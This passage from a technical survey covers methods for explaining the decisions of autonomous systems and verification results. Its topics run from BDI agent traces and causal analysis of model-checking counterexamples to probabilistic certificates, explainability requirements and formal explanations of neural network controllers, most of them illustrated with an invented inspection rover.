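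Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations usually are. Each tree had at least 20 nodes, a maximum depth of five levels and between two and five branches at each goal. These settings came from a published tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, Winikoff compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for each valid alternative. Once full explanations had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two example trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

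This is good evidence that the method can keep answers short in large programs, although the conditions in the random trees had no real meaning. A short answer may also leave out the reason someone needs. In Winikoff's experiment with people, discussed later, contrastive answers increased trust, but participants did not consistently prefer them.

The contrastive answer is probably enough for the rover's operator, but an engineer may also want the full list. The contrastive answer might omit a belief that the operator would take for granted, such as that C still needed a reading, even if that belief was wrong and caused the rover to divert.

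### Why the rover can't go to a forbidden waypoint

No trace can answer the nuclear inspector's question, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" Luckcuck and colleagues suggest a dry run, in which the Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction to go to X. The agent tries to select a suitable plan and finds none it can execute. The Explainer uses this result to report that, according to the map, X is closer to a drum than the rules allow.

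Engineers would have to modify the agent so that it could evaluate an instruction in this way, and make sure that a dry run cannot move the rover or change the agent's beliefs. They could test the modified agent in simulation before running it on the rover.

A dry run helps the inspector understand how the rule works, but it tests only one instruction with one set of beliefs. If another belief, such as a low battery, led the agent to a different plan that ignored the drum, the inspector would not find out. AJPF would cover this case, because it searches every combination of perceptions in the model. The proof supports the general claim that the agent never chooses such a waypoint, and the dry run gives the inspector an example they can follow.

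The inspector also has to know what the engineers proved. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating the verified formulas into ordinary language, so that people without a background in logic can check whether they match the site's requirements. They might notice, for example, that a formula covers waypoints but not the routes between them.

### Tying an explanation to one moment

A robot that does the same thing many times may have different reasons each time, and a goal-plan tree by itself does not distinguish between them. *AgentSpeaX*, presented by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues in 2026, addresses this by attaching a time to every reason and taking the reasons from the plans the agent carried out. It applies the method to Jason, another BDI programming language.

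Their example is a cleaning robot that checks one location after another. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at step 2, the explainer returns eight reasons with times. At step 1, the robot believed there was no garbage at its location, so it continued its round. At step 2, it believed there was garbage, so it selected a plan for taking the garbage away. Most of the remaining reasons are goals within that plan. Without the times, the two beliefs about garbage would contradict each other.

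Jason checks plans in the order they appear in the program and uses the first one that applies. The explainer therefore reports that the conditions for earlier plans did not hold. It reports a preference only if the programmer has supplied one, because otherwise readers might mistake the order of the plans for a preference.

If the explainer lacks information about what an action requires or changes, it leaves out the corresponding reasons. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues argue that these omissions can make explanations less detailed but not wrong. The explanations' correctness still depends on an accurate trace, and for the case study they converted the trace into the explainer's format by hand. They had built software that records Jason runs automatically, but not yet the part that converts those records for the explainer.

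### Rerunning the decision with a different action

Another way to explain a choice is to forbid it and see what goes wrong. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) does this for agents that follow policies, which are rules about what an agent may or must do. The programmer describes the problem in a logic language, and a program called a solver searches for the best solution. The agent can break a policy but incurs a penalty.

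The example agent schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies, 18 of which describe nurses' preferences. The penalty for breaking a preference is three points. The penalty for understaffing a shift is five points, plus one for each missing nurse. To explain why a nurse called Zelda had Saturday 3 February 2024 off, the program forbids that day off and runs the solver again. The new schedule breaks the policy that Zelda's days off should start on a Saturday, so the program gives that policy as the reason.

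The method is less reliable when the solver can't finish. To explain why a nurse, Howard, did not work the day shift on 8 February, the program forces him onto that shift. The solver then has too many schedules to search, so the program stops it after five seconds and uses the latest schedule found. In that schedule, another nurse, Yanni, has to work a night shift instead of the day shift she prefers. The program reports that "all possible schedules would violate policies" and adds a note that other schedules may break different ones. But an unfinished search can't rule out a schedule that breaks no policies.

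Nine of the 12 people Merhout and Inclezan surveyed understood the explanation about Howard on first reading, but nothing in it would have alerted them to the problem. The program could easily fix this by reporting whether the solver completed its search. If it did, the claim about all possible schedules has good support. Otherwise, the program should report only that it found no better schedule in the time available.

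The same approach could help with the rover. An engineer could use the trace to see which reasons led to C, then forbid that trip and rerun the decision with the same beliefs to see whether the rover would instead wait, try another waypoint or break a rule.

### Most autonomous systems are not BDI agents

The most obvious objection is that few deployed systems are controlled by a BDI agent. Dennis and Oren mention applications from air traffic management to healthcare, but most of the examples above are simulations, prototypes or designs. The Tempe car had no library of readable plans for an engineer to check, and adding a BDI-style explanation afterwards would not show how its software had made the decision.

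Engineers may not have to rebuild a whole system to benefit from BDI agents. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot in which a BDI agent acts as a safety function, and uses AJPF to check the agent against formal safety requirements. In principle, a small agent could block dangerous actions while less readable software did the rest of the job. Engineers could then explain why the agent blocked an action, but not necessarily why the other software proposed it.

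This approach seems most practical where people can list the important decisions in advance. A waste store has a limited number of waypoints and fairly stable rules, and a satellite has a small set of recovery procedures. City driving involves many more situations, and a plan library that covered them all might be too large for anyone to understand. Even there, a few rules could be worth separating out, such as when a car may move after a collision.

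Systems that create new plans while they operate are harder to verify and explain. Luckcuck and colleagues expect their design to work for systems that learn plans, provided that the agent and the Explainer can both read the plans. Engineers would also have to verify each new plan or restrict what it could do. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues warn that plans generated by language models may be harder to trace because they lack a stable structure.

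It may also be possible to describe other systems as if they were BDI agents. Winikoff cites work that builds a graph of an agent's observed behaviour and assigns intentions to it, so that some "why?" questions can be answered. But those intentions are part of the researchers' model and may play no role in the agent's software. An engineer could use them to guess the cause of a fault, then test the guess by changing the relevant input and rerunning the real system.

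## Counterexamples and causes: explaining how a requirement fails

AJPF's counterexamples are fairly readable because they involve beliefs and plans that engineers named themselves. When a requirement fails, many other model checkers return a table of values with a row for each variable and a column for each step. If a model of the rover had 40 yes-or-no variables and the failing run took 300 steps, the table would hold 12,000 values. An engineer could evaluate the formula on the run to confirm that it breaks the requirement, but would still have to find the few values responsible.

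A counterexample justifies the claim that a system breaks its specification, but it gives only a rudimentary idea of why the system behaves as it does. Baier, Funke and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowledge and understanding in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). Chockler argues in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that engineers need an additional tool to identify the causes of the error. Such a tool needs a definition of "cause" precise enough to compute.

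### What makes an event a cause

By the traditional test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This works for the rover's diversion, since without the obstacle signal the rover would have carried on to waypoint B. The test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues) illustrates this with a story from the philosophical literature. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so by the traditional test her throw was not a cause.

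The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. They describe a system using variables and equations, where each equation determines one variable from others. An intervention forces a variable to take a chosen value, whatever its equation would give, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. Roughly, a set of values is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

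1. The values and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the values would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables fixed.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The variables held fixed in condition 2 form a contingency. Under the contingency that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw either, so her throw is a cause. In a model that records only who threw, the same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause too. To avoid this, the model also needs to record whose rock hit the bottle. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009), an earlier draft of the same work, notes that the equations are typically obvious but the choice of variables may not be.

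### Marking the causes on a trace

Beer and colleagues applied this definition to counterexamples and built the result into RuleBase PE, IBM's formal verification platform, which marks the causes with red dots on the traces it displays. The typical user is a verification engineer who writes a requirement and runs the model checker but did not design the hardware. Before she can report a bug, she needs to know when the requirement fails and which of its conditions is responsible.

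The method considers only values that count against the requirement. Such a value is critical if changing it alone would mean that the trace no longer breaks the requirement. It is a cause if it is critical, or if changing other values that count against the requirement would make it critical while the requirement still fails.

The method is simple enough to apply by hand to a short run. The requirement is the one for the rover's diversion:

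always ( blocked → ( clear until atC ) )

In this invented run, "blocked" is true only at the step when the software records an obstacle. The dots mark the causes.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | no | no | yes ● | no | no |
| clear | yes | yes | yes | yes | no ● |
| atC | no | no | no ● | no ● | no ● |

The requirement fails at step 4, when the rover comes too close to a drum before reaching C. Up to step 3, it could still have reached C safely. "Blocked" at step 2 is a cause because, without it, the rover would not have had to stay clear in this run. "Clear" at step 4 is a cause because the rover would otherwise still have been on course to satisfy the requirement. "atC" has three dots because arriving at C at step 2, 3 or 4 would have satisfied the "until". Steps 0 and 1 have no dots because the rover had not yet recorded an obstacle.

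The dots reduce 15 values to five, and an engineer would probably start with "clear" at step 4. The dots for "atC" are less useful. A rover cannot jump to C at the moment it records an obstacle, but the method ignores such limits because it uses only the trace and the formula. This deliberate choice lets the method work with any model checker and with traces from simulations. The dots therefore show where the requirement fails, but the engineer still has to find out why the route planner took the rover past the drum.

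Contingencies matter when several things go wrong at once. Suppose the rover must always be clear of the drums, below a speed limit and in good light, and all three conditions fail at step 0. Correcting any one of them leaves the requirement broken, so none is critical. Each becomes critical once the other two are corrected, so all three get dots. Another technique, the minimal unsatisfiable core, finds the smallest sets of values that are enough to break the requirement. Here it gives three separate answers with one value each. An engineer who saw only the speed answer might correct the speed and find that the run still fails.

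Engineers can also rank the causes by degree of responsibility, a measure that Baier and colleagues describe. A value's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other values that would have to change before that value became critical. Each of the three simultaneous failures has a degree of 1/3, and each dot in the table has a degree of 1.

Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. RuleBase PE therefore uses an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace and the size of the formula. It never misses a cause but may mark some extra values. In the three examples based on real specifications that Beer and colleagues report, it marked no extra values.

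They call the running time negligible, which slightly understates it. A trace of 5,000 steps took under two seconds for one formula and 20 seconds for another. For a third, more complicated formula, a trace of only 1,000 steps took 70 seconds, which is a long wait for someone at a screen.

Users routinely relied on the dots in their work, and according to the draft, verification engineers also include them with the trace when they send a bug report to the designer. Beer and colleagues write that the dots make a counterexample substantially faster to understand, but they base this on experience and user feedback and give no measurements.

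Engineers may also need to know why a requirement passes. The rover would satisfy the requirement above if its model never recorded an obstacle, because the part about staying clear would then never apply. A vacuity check detects such empty successes by looking for parts of the requirement that don't affect the result. Chockler describes this check as standard in industrial model checkers. A related technique, coverage, changes parts of the model to find which ones the successful result depends on.

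### Causes in systems that keep running

Marking individual values works less well for a system that runs indefinitely. If the rover must eventually reach C and never does, its position at every step is a cause, so every step gets marked. A much better explanation would be that somebody held down the stop button from step 12 onwards.

In *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore define causes as properties of the whole input sequence, written in temporal logic. They test a proposed cause by taking the runs without it that are most similar to the real one and checking whether the effect disappears. Unlike the red dots, this method uses the model to work out what the system would have done with different inputs.

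Their main example is an arbiter, a program that shares a resource between users. Imagine one that gives two inspection robots permission to enter a narrow aisle. A badly designed arbiter might alternate between the robots, whether or not they ask. If robot 1 asks and then gets permission, its request was not the cause, because permission would still have arrived without the request if everything else had stayed the same. With an arbiter that responds only to requests, removing the request would also remove the permission.

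The cause is harder to identify if robot 1 asks at two consecutive steps and gets permission once, in response to the earlier request. Without that request, the later one would have produced permission a step later. The effect "robot 1 eventually gets permission" would still occur, so a simple comparison does not identify the earlier request as the cause. A contingency solves this by ruling out the later permission, as in the real run. Defining the effect as permission at the exact step when it arrived also works. Engineers using such a tool should therefore describe the effect as precisely as they can.

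Coenen and colleagues check a proposed cause. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that computes the cause, which is unique once engineers have fixed what counts as a similar run.

The computed cause may be too large to read, though. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) shows that its size can grow exponentially with the size of the system and doubly exponentially with the size of the effect. The paper also proves that some causes must be this large when written as automata (diagrams of states and transitions), so a better algorithm would not make them smaller.

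They also show that if a finite part of a run is enough to establish the effect, a finite part is also enough to establish the cause. "The rover eventually comes too close to a drum" is an effect of this kind, so an engineer can look for its cause in a finite part of the trace, even if the model allows the rover to run forever.

*Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) extends the approach to real-time systems, where counterexamples include the delays between actions. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues) extends it to hyperproperties, which are requirements that relate several runs to one another. For example, a rover may be required to choose the same route whenever it receives the same readings. No single run can violate this requirement, so the model checker has to return at least two runs, and the engineer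 needs an explanation that compares them.

### When one run cannot break the requirement

Many requirements on autonomous systems allow a small probability of failure. Engineers often model these systems as Markov decision processes. In each state, the system chooses among several actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. A strategy picks an action for each state, like a policy in reinforcement learning.

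Suppose the requirement is that the probability of a collision is at most 0.05, whatever strategy the rover uses. To show that this fails, an engineer needs one strategy with a higher collision probability and enough of its runs to prove it. The paths below are an invented example for a single strategy.

| How the rover hits a drum | Probability |
|---|---|
| The floor is wet and the rover skids | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
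| The floor is wet and the rover overshoots a turn | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| The camera fails and the rover drives into a drum | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

No single path breaks the bound, since the most likely one, the skid, has a probability of only 0.04. The paths exclude one another, so their probabilities can be added. The skid and the overshoot together have a probability of 0.06, so they form the smallest counterexample. The skid and the camera failure add up to only 0.05, which the requirement allows. Both paths in the counterexample start with a wet floor, so an engineer would probably look there first.

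A list of paths is much less helpful when the model contains a loop. For example, when the rover tries to turn in a tight aisle, each attempt might have a 0.1% chance of hitting a drum, a 0.9% chance of success and a 99% chance of leaving the rover where it started, ready to try again. The total probability of a collision is 10%, spread over infinitely many paths. The smallest set of collision paths with a combined probability above 5% contains 69 paths, which differ only in how many times the rover tries again.

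A minimal critical subsystem avoids this repetition. It is the smallest part of the model in which the probability of a collision exceeds the bound, counting only runs that stay inside that part. For the tight turn, it has two states, one for attempting the turn and one for the collision. In the wet-floor example, it has five states, for the start, the wet floor, the skid, the overshoot and the collision, and leaves out the camera failure and the safe arrival. Finding the smallest subsystem is hard in general, so an engineer may have to settle for a small one that may not be the smallest.

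The engineer also needs evidence that the probabilities are right, and a certificate can provide it. The certificate can list, for each state, a claimed minimum probability of a collision from that state. In the wet-floor example, the collision, the skid and the overshoot each get 1, because a skid or an overshoot always ends in a collision in this model. The wet floor gets 0.3, the start gets 0.06 and all other states get 0.

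A small program can check this list without searching any runs. At each state other than the collision, it confirms that the number is no larger than the average of the numbers for the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

- Wet floor: 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3
- Start: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Since 0.06 is more than 0.05, the requirement fails. The states with numbers above zero are also the states of the critical subsystem, so the list is evidence of the failure and also explains it. If the rover could circle forever without colliding or arriving, the program would have to check a further condition, because the numbers along the circle could be consistent with one another even with no real chance of a collision.

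A similar list can prove that a requirement holds. Each number is a claimed maximum, and the program checks that it is at least as large as the weighted average for every action the rover could choose, so the proof covers all strategies.

None of this settles what caused the collisions. Baier and colleagues report wide agreement among philosophers that a cause should make its effect more likely. In the example, the overall probability of a collision is 0.07, but it rises to 0.3 when the floor is wet and 0.1 when the camera fails, so both meet this condition. Baier and colleagues also warn that comparing probabilities can give strange results when events are correlated. If a moisture sensor turns on a warning light whenever the floor is wet, collisions are also more likely when the light is on, even though removing the bulb would not prevent any of them.

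### Strategies small enough to read

For a Markov decision process, a model checker can often compute a strategy that meets the requirement, or one that breaks it. The strategy is usually a table listing an action for every state, which may be too long for anyone to read. If the rover's state records which of 20 waypoints it is at, its battery level as a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, whether the way ahead is blocked and whether the light is poor, the table has 20 × 101 × 2 × 2 = 8,080 rows.

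A decision tree can represent the same strategy as a series of questions:

- Is the way ahead blocked? If not, continue.
- If it is, is the battery below 20%? If so, return to the charger. Otherwise, divert to another waypoint.

This tree replaces the 8,080 rows with two questions and three outcomes. It also shows that the strategy ignores the light, which an engineer might want to ask about. The example is deliberately simple, and a strategy with many exceptions could need a tree almost as large as the table. Algorithms that build such trees can make them smaller by ignoring states that the rover never reaches under the strategy.

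If the tree gives the same action as the table in every state the rover can reach, any proof about the strategy also applies to the tree. If someone then simplifies the tree, for example by merging rare exceptions into the main rule, the engineers need to run the model checker on the new version, because it describes a different strategy from the one they verified.

The tree describes what the strategy does but not why the battery threshold is 20%. An engineer could find out by lowering it to 15% and checking the requirement again. If the requirement fails, the counterexample might show the rover running out of power in an aisle. Later, we describe experiments on how well people read such formal output.

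### Making explainability a requirement

The methods so far explain a particular result. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) instead defines a requirement that a system always give people enough information to work out an explanation. A model checker could test this requirement before anyone uses the system.

Their logic combines the usual operators for time, such as "always", with knowledge and counterfactuals. A person knows something if it is true in every run that would have looked the same to them so far. A counterfactual such as "if the aisle had been clear, the rover might have gone to B" is true if the rover goes to B in at least one of the runs that are most similar to the actual one and in which the aisle is clear.

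Applied to the rover, suppose it diverts either because something blocks the aisle or because its battery is low, but never for both reasons at once. A requirement for the operator might read:

always ( diverted → K( aisleClear ⇒ toB ) or K( batteryFull ⇒ toB ) )

Here K means "the operator knows", and the double arrow stands for the counterfactual. Whenever the rover diverts, the operator must know of a particular change that could have let it continue to B. If the operator's screen shows only the new destination, a diversion caused by an obstacle looks the same as one caused by a low battery. Clearing the aisle would help only in the first case, so the operator knows neither counterfactual and the requirement fails. Displaying the reason for the diversion would fix this.

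Finkbeiner and Siber use a simplified hiring system as an example. In each round, an applicant applies with certain attributes while a recruiter chooses the attributes to look for, and the applicant gets an offer if the two sets match. In one version, the applicant sees the recruiter's choice afterwards, so a rejected applicant can work out which attributes would have led to an offer. In the other, the choice stays hidden, and a rejected applicant knows only that something should have been different. Seeing the choice doesn't improve the applicant's chance of an offer, because both sides choose at the same time, but it lets the applicant explain every rejection.

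The logic can express several grades of explainability. A weak requirement is satisfied if the applicant knows that some different application would have succeeded, even without knowing which one. Another requirement also accepts explanations that depend on the recruiter choosing differently. Designers can also exclude changes that a person could not reasonably make, such as a change of gender in the hiring example.

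Finkbeiner and Siber prove that model checking for this logic is decidable if the system has finitely many states, meaning that there is an algorithm that always finishes and gives the right answer. They do this by translating each requirement into an existing logic that compares runs, for which such an algorithm is already known.

Checking explainability could take an enormous amount of computation. With the current translation, the complexity is a tower of exponents (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) that gets taller as knowledge and counterfactual operators are nested. Finkbeiner and Siber do not work out the exact complexity, but they point out that combining knowledge and time alone already leads to this complexity, and that their own requirements contain little nesting. They have not built a tool or run any experiments, and the hiring system is their only worked example.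 Their proof shows that explainability can be checked in principle, but not yet that checking it is practical for a system like the rover.

The definition of knowledge also assumes a person who remembers everything they have observed and draws every conclusion that follows. An operator who has forgotten a message from ten minutes ago still "knows" its consequences in this logic. The requirement therefore ensures that the information is available, not that anybody understands it. Schwammberger, in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, similarly distinguishes correct explanations, which follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, from good ones, which must also measurably help their audience.

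### One trace, several answers

Researchers disagree about what a cause is, and their definitions can identify different causes for the same trace, which is a serious objection to all these methods. Baier and colleagues distinguish three main versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition alone (original, updated and modified), which differ mainly in the contingencies they allow.

The two definitions identify different causes for the rover that was too close to a drum, too fast and in poor light. Under the definition that Beer and colleagues adapted, each of the three faulty values is a cause, because a contingency may change the other two. Under the modified definition, which Coenen and colleagues use as their starting point, a contingency can only hold variables at the values they actually had. Correcting the distance alone then never repairs the run, because the speed and the light remain faulty,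 and the only cause is all three faulty values together. An engineer would examine the same three values under either definition, but the difference might matter a great deal to three suppliers disputing who caused the failure.

Beer and colleagues' method and minimal unsatisfiable cores sometimes also mark different values. In an example from Beer and colleagues, the system must acknowledge every request at the next step, but the trace has unanswered requests at steps 2 and 3. Their method marks only the request at step 2 and the missing acknowledgement at step 3, because it explains the first failure. Minimal unsatisfiable cores also include the later failure.

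Definitions based on similar runs depend on how engineers measure similarity. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) makes this choice explicit by using a distance between runs. For models with only yes-or-no variables, one such distance reproduces the traditional test of whether the effect would have happened anyway. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) extract the main features of the Halpern-Pearl definition so that it can apply to any model in which counterfactuals have a meaning, but somebody still has to supply the counterfactuals. Finkbeiner and Siber built on plain counterfactuals partly because researchers disagree about which more refined definition works beyond a few examples.

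The disagreement matters less for debugging than it might seem, because a claim about a cause implies what would happen if something changed, and an engineer can often test that by making the change and rerunning the system. Two tools may name different causes for the same near miss, and both predictions may be correct. To allow such tests, a tool should report which changes it considered and show the alternative run in which the failure disappears.

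The objection is much stronger when people use causes to assign blame. In the Cruise accident, experts disagreed about whether the robotaxi should have anticipated that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit. Its failure to anticipate this and brake could count as a cause of the initial impact if the alternatives include a robotaxi that does both, but not if they include only different behaviour by the human driver. An algorithm can calculate the consequences of either set of alternatives, but regulators and courts have to decide which alternatives were reasonable to expect.

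## Provable explanations of neural network controllers

Many robots are controlled by neural networks, which have no plans or named conditions for an engineer to trace. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the total. The last layer usually gives each possible action a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. An engineer can print every weight and still not know which inputs mattered. However, the weights define an exact mathematical function, so it is possible to prove that certain inputs were enough to produce a decision.

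### Inputs that guarantee or change a decision

The idea is easiest to see in a controller small enough to check by hand. It receives three warning signals, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1, and it brakes if

3a + 2b + c ≥ 4

Suppose all three signals are 1. The total is 6, so the controller brakes.

An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are. If N is the network, v is the actual input and d is the decision, a set E of inputs is sufficient when

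for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = d

The set of all inputs is always sufficient, but it doesn't show which inputs matter. Researchers therefore look for minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if they lose any input. In the example, a and b together guarantee a total of at least 5, and a and c guarantee at least 4. Signal a alone guarantees only 3, as do b and c together, which is too low. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}.

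A contrastive explanation is a set of inputs that could flip the decision if they changed. A set C qualifies when

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and N(x) ≠ d

Changing a to 0 reduces the total to 3, so {a} is enough to flip the decision. Changing only b leaves 4 and changing only c leaves 5, but changing both leaves 3. The minimal sets are therefore {a} and {b, c}. Unlike the contrastive answers from BDI agents, these sets do not depend on a particular alternative, because any other decision counts as a flip.

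For a real network, engineers leave the checking to a program called a verifier. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) write a query as ⟨P, N, Q⟩, where P is a condition on the input, N is the network and Q is a condition on the output. The verifier either finds an input that satisfies P and produces an output that satisfies Q, or proves that none exists. To test whether {a, c} is sufficient, P is "a = 1 and c = 1" and Q is "the controller does not brake". The verifier would find no such input, so {a, c} is sufficient. To test whether {b, c} is contrastive, P is "a = 1" and Q stays the same. The verifier would find an input with b and c both 0, so {b, c} is contrastive.

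### From single queries to minimal sets

A greedy algorithm finds a minimal sufficient set by holding every input at its actual value, then trying to free the inputs one at a time.

| Attempt | Signals still held at 1 | Could the controller fail to brake? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free a | b, c | Yes, if a = 0 (total 3) | Keep a |
| Free b | a, c | No (total at least 4) | Free b |
| Free c | a | Yes, if b = c = 0 (total 3) | Keep c |

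The algorithm returns {a, c} after three queries, one for each input. If it had tried c first, it would have freed c and returned {a, b}. Both answers are correct, so an engineer who sees only {a, c} shouldn't conclude that b was irrelevant. The order can also affect the size of the answer, because a minimal sufficient set may be larger than the minimum (smallest) one. Finding the minimum can take exponentially many queries.

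Engineers can also derive the sufficient sets from the contrastive sets, because every sufficient set must share at least one input with every contrastive set. Otherwise, the decision could flip while every input in the sufficient set stayed fixed, and the guarantee would be false. In the example, {a} means that every sufficient set must include a, and {b, c} means that it must also include b or c. The minimal sets that satisfy both conditions are {a, b} and {a, c}, the same sets found earlier. The procedure also works in reverse, since the minimal sets that share an input with both {a, b} and {a, c} are {a} and {b, c}.

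This relationship is called hitting-set duality. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace it to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults. The duality is useful in practice because neural networks are often sensitive to small changes, so small contrastive sets tend to be easy to find. Once a program has found them all, a separate solver can pick the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one input from each.

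### The dispute over SHAP

In the braking example, SHAP correctly ranks a as the most important signal. If all eight combinations of signals are equally likely, a scores about 0.46, and b and c score about 0.08 each. The scores do not show whether a was enough on its own or also needed b or c.

Feature attributions can also point to the wrong input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, the output is therefore 1, and changing the first input would change it, while changing only the second would not.

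SHAP starts from the average output, which is 0.75, and adds the inputs in every possible order:

- If it adds the first input first, the average rises to 1 (+0.25). Adding the second input then changes nothing (0).
- If it adds the second input first, the average rises to 1.25 (+0.5). Adding the first input then lowers it to 1 (−0.25).

SHAP gives the first input a score of 0 because its effects cancel out. It gives the second input 0.25 because its averages include cases where the first input is 0, and in those cases the second input matters a great deal. An engineer who trusted these scores would investigate the second input, even though it could not have mattered here.

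Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have published a series of such examples. They call an input relevant if it appears in at least one minimal abductive explanation. By duality, a relevant input also appears in at least one minimal contrastive explanation, and an irrelevant input appears in neither kind. In a three-input model from Létoffé and colleagues, the only relevant input scores 0, while the two irrelevant inputs score about 0.08 and −0.5. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) includes a case where an irrelevant input has the largest absolute score.

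*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that some attribution tools aim to rank inputs by importance, not to select the relevant ones. A score of 0 correctly means that the first input's average effect is zero, and an engineer comparing models may want that average. But a score of 0 for the decisive input seriously misleads someone trying to work out why one decision went wrong.

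The examples are also tiny. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that the early critique relied on enumerating functions exhaustively, which does not scale beyond a few inputs. To address the objection that practical classifiers might behave better, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial experiments on publicly available classifiers, which also produced misleading scores. It also states that computing exact Shapley values for complex classifiers is completely unrealistic. The examples prove that SHAP's definition can mislead, but they do not show how often it misleads engineers in practice.

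Engineers can also use attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP on networks far too large for any verifier, because these methods only need to run the model many times.

Létoffé and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps SHAP's rule for sharing credit but changes what the inputs get credit for. In a simple version, a group of inputs scores 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In their two-input example, the first input would get all the credit. In the braking example, a would get two-thirds, and b and c one-sixth each. The drawback is that finding the groups that guarantee the output again requires proof.

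### Explaining several decisions in a row

A robot makes many decisions on one trip, and each affects what it senses next. Bassan, Amir and colleagues therefore define explanations for runs of k steps. If the controller passed through states s₁ to s_k and chose actions a₁ to a_k, an explanation lists a set of inputs for each step, E₁ to E_k. It is valid when

for all possible runs x₁, …, x_k: if xᵢ matches sᵢ on the inputs in Eᵢ at every step, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ at every step

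A possible run must follow the system's transition rules, which describe how one state can lead to the next. These rules can make explanations much shorter. For example, if a robot's target never moves, fixing the target's position at step 1 also fixes it at every later step, so the explanation needs to include that position only once.

The obvious way to check such an explanation is to unroll the network by joining k copies of it into one large network, with the transition rules linking each copy to the next. The greedy algorithm can then treat the whole run as a single decision. But verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so the time for each query may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Unrolling a run of ten steps produces a network with ten times as many inputs and neurons, and the algorithm makes a separate query for every input.

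Explaining each step separately and combining the results is much faster. The combined explanation is still valid, but it ignores the transition rules and may include information that an earlier step already determines.

The incremental method uses the rules without unrolling the network. It first holds every input fixed at every step, then frees as many as it can at step 1. Because the later inputs are still fixed, no later action can change unless the first one does, so the verifier only has to check the first action. The method then keeps its result for step 1 and starts freeing inputs at step 2. The first action is already guaranteed, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network, along with the rule linking the two states. The same is true at every later step.

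Bassan, Amir and colleagues find the smallest explanation with a reverse method based on contrastive sets. The method looks for inputs that could change the action at one step, then works backwards to check whether the earlier steps allow the change. Some changes are possible on their own, while others require changes at earlier steps too. For example, if the target moves at step 3, it must also have been somewhere else at steps 1 and 2. If the earlier steps rule a change out, the method discards it. After the method has found all the contrastive sets for the run, a solver finds the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one from each. In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it is much less when each step depends only on the few before it.

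The experiments used two small navigation problems. In GridWorld, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Its network has 8 inputs per state: two coordinates for the agent, two for the target and four obstacle sensors. The table gives the results for 931 runs, with a time limit of three hours per step. Sizes count an input separately at each step.

| Aim | Method | Average time | Average size | Runs solved |
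|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Unrolling | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest | Unrolling | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Smallest | Incremental | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| Smallest | Reverse | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

Explaining each step separately also took about a second when the aim was a minimal explanation, but the combined explanations averaged 34 inputs.

Times and sizes cover only the runs that each method solved. The sizes of the smallest explanations are also hard to reconcile. Unrolling and the reverse method should both find the minimum, but the largest explanation has 32 inputs for unrolling and 16 for the reverse method, even though the reverse method solved nearly every run. The reverse method is probably still much better, because it solved so many more runs.

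The second problem used TurtleBot, a robot platform with nine inputs per state: seven distance readings and the angle and distance to the target. The incremental method had a much smaller advantage here, averaging 764 seconds compared with 1,084 for unrolling. Both produced explanations with about six inputs. The reverse method again did well, solving 96.8% of runs compared with 27.1% for unrolling.

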